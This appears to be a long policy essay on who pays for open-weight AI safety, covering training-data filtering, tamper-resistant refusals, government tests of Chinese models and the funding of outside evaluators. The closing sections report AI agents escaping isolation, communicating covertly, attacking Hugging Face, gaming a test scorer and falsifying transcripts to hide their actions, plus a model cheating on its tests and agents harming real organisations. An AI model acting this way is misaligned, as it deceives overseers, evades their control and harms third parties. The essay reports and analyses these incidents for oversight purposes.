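*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests that alternative in the most promising experiment so far. The researchers came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed text about dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, from the training data, then trained models from scratch on what was left.

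The researchers used an existing model to extract a list of specialist terms from thousands of biology papers. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, they used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and put them back.

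The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with questions on biology related to biological threats, as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
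| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than chance on the second test. It did better on the first, possibly because models can learn tricks for answering multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

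Filtering failed when the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt, such as the abstract of the paper they were asking about. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text in the prompt. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web for such information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a task that requires understanding and combining dozens of papers.

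Casper therefore overstated the protection when he said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper itself describes filtering as useful but "not unbreakable", and says that stronger attacks than those tested would probably recover more.

The method also works only for some harms. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of those documents. But a model can learn from almost any text to be abusive or to go along with a criminal's request, and other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not produce a durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues also report that one version of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss, so success may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

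### What filtering would cost a developer

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the filter took 0.83 per cent as many calculations as training the model. Filtering could be a larger share of the cost, because developers pay for chips by the hour even when the chips are partly idle. The filtering run used 80 NVIDIA H100 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost around $8,600 at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour. If each chip performed 400 trillion calculations a second during training, training one model would cost about $65,000, and filtering would add 13 per cent. For a much larger model trained on the same data, filtering could be a far smaller share of the cost.

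The knowledge a model loses through filtering could matter more to a developer than the cost of the chips. The strict filter discarded many harmless documents, and a drug company might not want a model trained without them. General tests with few questions on specialist biology might not reveal the loss. A better classifier would discard fewer harmless documents, but somebody would have to pay experts to label its training examples.

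A closed developer could get around this by filtering the training data, then letting vetted scientists use the model with a private library of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. An open-weight developer could offer the same library as a service but could not stop users from building their own.

### Does raising the cost of an attack help?

The main objection to this research is that the safeguards cannot stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. They accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

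O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training data may cost an attacker much more than computing. The dataset and tests they used cost their original creators more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and find expert help. They also suggest that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the stand-ins used in research. Nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need, so the estimate is uncertain.

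A bigger weakness in the reply is that only the first attacker has to pay. As Tse and colleagues point out, one person can alter a model and pass it on to many users. Suppose a safeguard raises the cost of an attack from $100 to $50,000, and 1,000 people would each pay up to $500 for the altered model. None of them can afford to make it alone, but if one wealthy group makes it and posts it online, all 1,000 get it free. The safeguard protects the public only if those who can afford to break it don't want to share the result, or if hosting sites remove the copies quickly.

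People who remove refusals often want to share the altered models. The developer of the popular removal software told NPR, in a report republished by WXXI News, that he objected to a few companies deciding what was acceptable. He was also working to keep his software available if hosting sites took down altered models. Tamper-resistant refusals would have to withstand every attempt by people like him, and TamperBench gives little reason to expect that they would.

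Filtering the training data is more likely to work against the same people. Software that removes refusals cannot restore biology that the model never learned, and an amateur who wants an uncensored chatbot has little reason to collect texts on pathogens. Filtering would probably do little to stop a group that spent $50,000 to build a weapons model, but that group might keep its model secret, so filtering could still keep the same help from thousands of less capable people.

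Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different concern in the Financial Times report, that a model without knowledge of a danger might fail to detect when somebody is using it maliciously. This is a disadvantage for a closed model or a deployer's chatbot, where a refusal can still stop the user, but it matters less once somebody has removed the model's refusals.

On this evidence, filtering out narrow areas of dangerous knowledge is worth funding even though it is imperfect. Tamper-resistant refusals are still a research problem, and a developer that paid for today's versions would mostly get a worse model.

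### Who paid for the research

The acknowledgements and affiliations in the two recent papers show how many organisations it took to fund them.

| Funder | Contribution | Project |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | Donated chips used to develop the filters | Deep Ignorance |
| UK AI Security Institute | Researchers' time | Deep Ignorance |
| Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship | Part of O'Brien's financial support | Deep Ignorance |
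| GW4, a group of British universities, and the Met Office | Maintained the Isambard computers used for the attacks | Deep Ignorance |
| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Computing for the experiments | TamperBench |
| Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council | A research grant to one professor | TamperBench |
| University of Waterloo | An endowed chair | TamperBench |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | Support for three of the researchers | TamperBench |
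| German research ministry | Support for the same three researchers | TamperBench |
| Ontario, the Canadian government and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors | Some of the resources | TamperBench |

Neither paper gives the size of any award. Much of the support went to people or institutions whose work extends beyond open-weight models, so the lists don't show how much money was specifically for tamper resistance. Schmidt Sciences, another foundation that funds AI safety research, appears in neither list. Thinking Machines does publish the size of its open-weight safety grants, which are up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits.

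Training the models was probably the largest expense for Deep Ignorance. At the invented prices above, training the team's several models would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks the company Prime Intellect for fixing hardware problems during training but does not say who paid for the chips.

CoreWeave may have had a commercial motive like NVIDIA's, because safer open-weight models could bring it customers. But any sales would be hard to trace to this research, so publicity or goodwill is at least as likely a motive. EleutherAI has a more direct interest. In *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the paper, the non-profit says it wants ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, because safeguards that merely suppress knowledge have little chance of working once users can bypass the developer's monitored service.

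The Center for AI Safety deserves some credit for its part in TamperBench. It paid for computing that exposed weaknesses in TAR, a method several of its own researchers had helped create. A company selling TAR would have had less reason to do that.

Relying on so many small contributions makes safeguards hard to sustain. A one-year research fellowship doesn't pay for maintaining the software afterwards. Safeguards also need repeated testing as attacks improve, and that work is harder to present to a funder as a new discovery.

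### Gaps that need money

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in the safety of open-weight models. Some need new ideas, such as how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge after training without damaging everything else it knows. For others, researchers know roughly what to do but can't afford to do it at the necessary scale:

- **Testing against more attacks.** Trying every combination of attack and setting is too expensive. In TamperBench, 40 settings for each of nine attacks on 21 models would come to 7,560 trials, and most of those models were small.
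- **Checking altered models.** Hosting sites struggle to find models that break their rules among the huge number people upload. Testing how each one responds to further tampering would require still more computing.
- **Tracing where models came from.** With current methods, working out which models on a site like Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons. The results could help hosts find other copies of a harmful model.
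- **Filtering more kinds of data.** A filter for English biology papers won't catch the same facts in other languages or in images. Developers may also discover a filter's mistakes only after an expensive training run, and then have to start again.

A government or foundation could fund all of this without waiting for a perfect safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses work on several of these problems, including better selection of training data and tests of models deliberately fine-tuned for harm, but its endorsement does not fund that work.

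Funding alone would not remove every obstacle to this research. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith. Developers could make that promise at very little cost.

Filtering also depends on the developer, because it has to happen before training. O'Brien and colleagues could test it on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but no ordinary research grant would cover training a leading model from scratch. Even if grants pay for a better filter, a company such as Meta or Alibaba would still have to apply it to the training data for its next model and accept any loss of useful knowledge.

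## Chinese open-weight models and the government institutes that test them

Many of the developers that would have to adopt data filtering are Chinese, because most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it on hacking tests a month later. Western governments have little influence over how these companies train their models, but they can test the finished models, and the UK and the US each fund a public institute to do so.

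### What the developers sell

Like Alder in the earlier example, the main Chinese developers give their weights away and earn money by running the models for customers. Alibaba sells hosting for Qwen. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model in spring 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Other hosts can sell the same models and, like Birch, would share the benefit of a free safety tool. Moonshot had less reason to worry about this in July 2026. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Since Moonshot couldn't serve more customers, it would have lost few sales to another host, but it also had little to gain from a guard model that attracted more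 customers.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees were arguing for action against Chinese models, so I would treat their account with some caution, but large losses would not be surprising. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and by July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, about 600 times that revenue, so its investors are evidently paying for growth.

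The committees also report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. As with Muse Spark Open, fees from large hosts could help pay for free safety tools.

A government that subsidises developers could require safety work in return. China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. It is too early to tell whether those rules will increase spending on safety.

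### Free guard models from Alibaba and Ant Group

Alibaba has published a family of free guard models called Qwen3Guard. According to *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), it trained them on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, compared with about 14,000 for Meta's first Llama Guard.

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe, and the deployer decides how to treat it. If a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant how many sleeping pills are dangerous, Qwen3Guard might label the question controversial. Strict mode would treat it as unsafe, and loose mode would let it through. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the models ranked first on 8 of 14 public English tests. On a multilingual test of user messages, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 84.8 in one language in strict mode but 40.5 in loose mode.

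Researchers outside Alibaba have also used Qwen3Guard. *The Forgotten Shield*, a paper on safety in medical AI models, used the 8-billion-parameter version to judge whether those models' answers were safe, instead of building a new classifier.

In July 2026 Ant Group, the Chinese payments company behind Alipay, released four guard models for AI agents under the name SingGuard-NSFA. Its AI Security Lab built them, so Ant presumably paid for the work. Ant Group's *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF* says the models are free under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* says Ant built them on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5.

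SingGuard checks for 185 kinds of threat, such as prompt injections, attempts to steal passwords and requests that would make an agent delete files. A fast mode classifies a message in about 50 milliseconds, so a business can run it before the agent acts. A slower mode produces explanations for staff who review decisions later. A business can add detection for a new threat by training a small extra classifier, without retraining the whole model. These classifiers also work with other guard models, and Llama Guard 3 scored 17.6 points higher on one of Ant's tests when Ant added them.

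*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports that all four models scored at least 94 per cent on Ant's own tests, which cover 133 languages. The largest scored 91.3 per cent on a test that Ant adapted from five public datasets. These results may overstate SingGuard's performance because seven AI models decided the correct labels by majority vote, and three of the seven were Qwen models. A guard model built on Qwen could make the same mistakes as those three. SingGuard also reads one message at a time, so an attacker could evade it by dividing a request into several harmless-looking steps.

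Spolsky's complement argument fits Qwen3Guard well, since Alibaba sells hosting for the models that Qwen3Guard helps protect. Ant's motive is harder to identify. As a payments company, it needs agents that don't leak account details, and giving the tool away cost little once it had built it. Like Llama Guard, both tools protect the deployer.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that, in the meantime, Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users.

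*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Even limits that end when the weights are released give defenders some time to fix software.

Z.ai also publishes a register of flaws for that purpose. By 18 August it listed 2,436 findings, 53 of them public and the rest under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The company Clouditera Security had submitted 56 per cent of the findings and university laboratories many others, so Z.ai was not paying for all this work itself.

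Z.ai helped write the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, but CAISI notes that the company reported no GLM-5.2 results on tests of cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to have released a guard model comparable to Alibaba's.

### How far behind are the open models?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers also worked on Deep Ignorance, compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

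The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security training, and eight needed an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

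The second part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because the test used few simulated networks. The networks also had no defenders.

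AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that these results measure only hacking ability. They also can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will soon match the large improvements that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. The true gap could be slightly smaller, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models.

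Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

### The US test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, based on nine tests in five subjects. DeepSeek's own results had put the model close to ones only two months old.

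| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Olympiad-style mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Combined rating | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI calculated the combined rating with a method from school testing, which treats each AI model as a student. The chance that a model solves a task is

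p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

The eight-month figure depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so one set of abstract puzzles counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. DeepSeek did badly on the puzzles and very well at mathematics, so giving mathematics more weight would have made the gap look smaller. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of the tests used non-public material, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

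The choice of model for the price comparison had an even larger effect. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. AISI compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved, and found that Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek $0.28. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a business choosing the cheapest adequate model, while AISI's is more useful to one already paying for Opus.

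### Are the tests biased against China?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI claimed that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening, but an index from the private company Artificial Analysis showed it was fairly steady. When CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it announced it had found "shortcomings and risks" and warned of possible danger to American national security.

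The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), republished a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the introduction, the editor writes that the report does not represent objective fact and that warnings like the report's serve to lobby for suppressing China.

The measurements themselves are fairly reliable. CAISI and AISI both judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, though their agreement is only partly reassuring because the two institutes work together. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a more independent check from the research group Epoch AI, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind, which suggests it is not exaggerating China's lag in hacking.

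American officials could also have political reasons to prefer either a large gap, to reassure voters, or a small one, to justify restrictions on Chinese models. The House committees emphasised an American developer's claim that Z.ai's newest model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning, although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind.

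Bias is a more serious concern in CAISI's comparison of safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese ones without added filters, as a business would run them on its own machines. The comparison included no American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss. A reader could therefore mistake a difference between closed and open-weight models for one between American and Chinese models.

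CAISI did publish a result that favoured Z.ai. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. It was also better than the other open-weight models at withstanding attacks tailored to it, though not as good as the closed American ones.

### Who can run these tests?

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers. It didn't need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not change that copy. Private evaluators can do the same. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and sometimes broke the instructions for its tests.

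A paying customer can test the public version of a closed model, but its filters may block the questions that matter most. To measure what the American models could do, CAISI used versions with those filters off, which only their developers could arrange. The developer of a closed model can also replace it after the test, so the result may no longer apply.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had launched it as a service but before its weights were available. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single set of 41 software flaws. K3 scored 32 per cent on that set, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never gained full control of the target program, which the best closed models did in about half the cases.

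CAISI had access to GLM-5.2's weights but tested the model with its trained refusals intact, while acknowledging that users can remove them. Its safeguard results therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model with prompts alone. To learn what the model could do for a determined attacker, CAISI would have to retrain it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did with their own models before release.

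### Inspect and the cost of testing

AISI also created and maintains Inspect, free software for testing AI models, so that institutes and companies don't each have to write their own. An evaluator supplies the tasks and a way to score the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, gives the model tools if it is working as an agent, and records what happens.

CAISI used Inspect's ready-made agent to test both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also used a science test that AISI provides for Inspect and rebuilt a public hacking test to run on Inspect. British taxpayers therefore saved an American agency some work at almost no extra cost. AI developers can also use Inspect for free, which makes it a public good in the economic sense. Sharing Inspect makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in it could affect every evaluator that uses it.

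Neither institute appears to publish what share of its budget goes to open-weight models. Computing was probably a small part of the cost of AISI's study. At the developers' advertised prices, ten attempts at the simulated network attack cost about $460 for GLM-5.2 (about $46 each) and $12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (about $1.19 each). The 70 short tasks would have added only about $400 at the same rate, even if GLM-5.2 had used its full allowance on every attempt. AISI used other hosts, so its actual bill may have differed.

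The larger expense is paying experts to build a simulated network and write tasks whose answers are not already online. AISI can then test the next model with the same network and tasks for little more than the cost of computing.

Testing dangerous abilities also requires secure facilities. In July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anyone may be free to test an open-weight model, but an evaluator that can't afford secure facilities could cause the kind of harm it is testing for.

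### After a bad result

CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Z.ai published the weights. The results of the joint test of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. Moonshot released them even though K3 had completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards had not stopped it from trying.

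The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu. Businesses would get a warning sooner, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded. A rushed test could also miss weaknesses that take longer to find.

Governments can still decide what they buy. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, says CAISI has an agreement with the US General Services Administration to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing. Enforcing a rule against a particular model is harder when other companies build on it, because a purchasing office that checks only a product's name can miss the underlying model. People who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model that received government money, found that it was a version of DeepSeek V3.

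Trade restrictions are limited in a similar way. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it, but its model weights are still available to download.

A government can also warn the likely victims. AISI treats the four-to-seven-month gap as time for defenders to prepare, since the abilities of today's closed models may soon be available without safeguards. The House committees report that hackers used a Chinese attack tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Public money to repair vulnerable software would help against such attacks whichever country's model the attacker used.

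A government could pay for a guard model and give it to businesses that already run a Chinese model, as Alibaba and Ant have done with theirs. For even less money, it could fund tests of how well those businesses' existing tools work with GLM or Kimi. These measures would protect the pharmacy's customers but not the banks, because the attackers would run the model without the guard.

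## Outside evaluators, audit laws and who pays for them

AISI and CAISI test models at taxpayers' expense, so a developer can't cut off their income after a bad result. A private third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety claims, lacks this protection. It needs funding and, if the model is closed or unreleased, access from the developer.

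### Where an evaluator's money can come from

The developer can pay the evaluator a fee, as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Under this policy OpenAI can't pay more for a favorable result, but it can still choose a different assessor next time. The contract excerpts in the post also treat the assessor's own work as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes anything.

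Anthropic has also paid outsiders to build new tests. On 1 July 2024 it opened a funding programme for tests of whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people. Anthropic wrote that demand for good safety evaluations exceeded supply, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. It did not announce a total, and it is unclear how much it has paid out since. Tests written by outsiders are a public good only if others can use them, and The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it would share the results with the rest of the industry.

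A developer can also pay an evaluator with free use of its models. Such credits, like Thinking Machines' Tinker credits, cost the developer less than their face value, and the evaluator can't spend them on salaries.

Donations can pay for tests that nobody would buy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to the research group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A gift this large frees Epoch AI from asking developers for money, but it also makes one foundation's priorities very important.

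The last option is a pooled fund, in which several companies or a government put up the money and somebody else chooses who gets it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund that October with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. The non-profit Meridian Institute ran the fund until 2025, when Meridian closed and the Forum took over, which weakened the separation between the companies and the people spending their money. The fund started with only about half the amount of Epoch AI's single gift.

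### Three evaluators and their income

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all tested OpenAI's models, but they support themselves in different ways.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit | For-profit public benefit corporation since 2026 | For-profit company |
| Main support | Donations | Investors and some philanthropy, with products in development | Investors and customers |
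| What it gets from developers | Free access and credits, but no payment | Evaluation and research work; fees undisclosed | Contracts |

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AISI, and it earns a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its largest disclosed sum came from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million.

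METR has also become stricter about individual donors. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it would accept donations from AI companies' employees, as long as those employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

An independent evaluator has to raise money for staff and security. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruitment because AI companies were offering such high pay. Evaluators need security because holding a developer's secrets makes them a target. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

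Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, used to depend on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $2,178,700 grant to it. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to grow beyond what a non-profit could serve. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, but Apollo did not disclose the amount.

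Apollo is building software to monitor AI agents that write code, and it wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. It could therefore be evaluating a company while trying to sell it a product. Apollo has put the product team in a separate part of the organisation. It has also reserved one board seat, and will later reserve a second, for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of profit. These measures do more to protect Apollo's mission than to keep a particular report unbiased, because directors are unlikely to check every finding.

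Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is the most commercial of the three. It tests how well models can attack computer systems and how well defences withstand those attacks. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and had annual revenue in the millions. OpenAI, Anthropic and governments are among its clients, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*.

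Those contracts could bias Irregular when it tests a competitor's model, as it did with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, but they don't make its unfavourable findings wrong. Anyone with the hardware and expertise can repeat the tests on the published weights, which is a better check on bias than any contract term.

Outsiders can't always learn who tested a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. Another respondent preferred not to name the organisations it had used.

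### What METR could see at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work and its limits.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $22,000 per person-day on site. The credits were probably worth far more than the salaries. If METR had paid for them from the $17 million in Audacious money, about 42 such investigations would have used it all.

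For that money, METR got more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files from OpenAI, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through part of OpenAI's software-download system. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts to experiment with hiding what they did.

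The Decoder has summarised what METR thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident requires. The table compares those requirements with what METR got at OpenAI.

| What METR says it needs | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model that did most of the work, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, for dates that OpenAI chose |
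| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

(The Decoder also lists experiments that remove part of the training data to see what changes, which METR considers useful for still deeper investigations.)

OpenAI deserves credit for widening METR's access. It originally planned a single two-day visit, during which METR had a selection of about 285 transcripts. By the third visit, OpenAI had added a much fuller set and let METR process ten times as much text per minute. METR revised its report substantially as a result. But METR had no right to return, so a less cooperative company could have left it with the thinner version of the report.

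The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

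METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. Checking the results with a competitor's model would have helped, but METR would have had to pay for it and get OpenAI's permission to send the transcripts to another company.

METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it says in a footnote that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing a fee had protected METR from losing income, but it could still lose the access it needs to investigate a closed model.

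### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These "embedded" evaluators could watch a model develop instead of testing it just before launch. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which originate much earlier.

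Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for outside evaluation, which Accenture's AI business Faculty carries out, while non-profit evaluators use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Donors therefore pay for part of the scrutiny of a company that took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, but it also helps other companies adopt Claude, under a partnership that Anthropic has promoted as a way to bring products to market sooner. A damaging report could hurt that business. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant commercial ties to a developer should be an embedded evaluator. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's own requirements include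 financial and operational independence, which is hard to reconcile with choosing Accenture.

By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic and access similar to its own risk assessors', according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. The redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research showed how much evidence such terms can still keep from readers.

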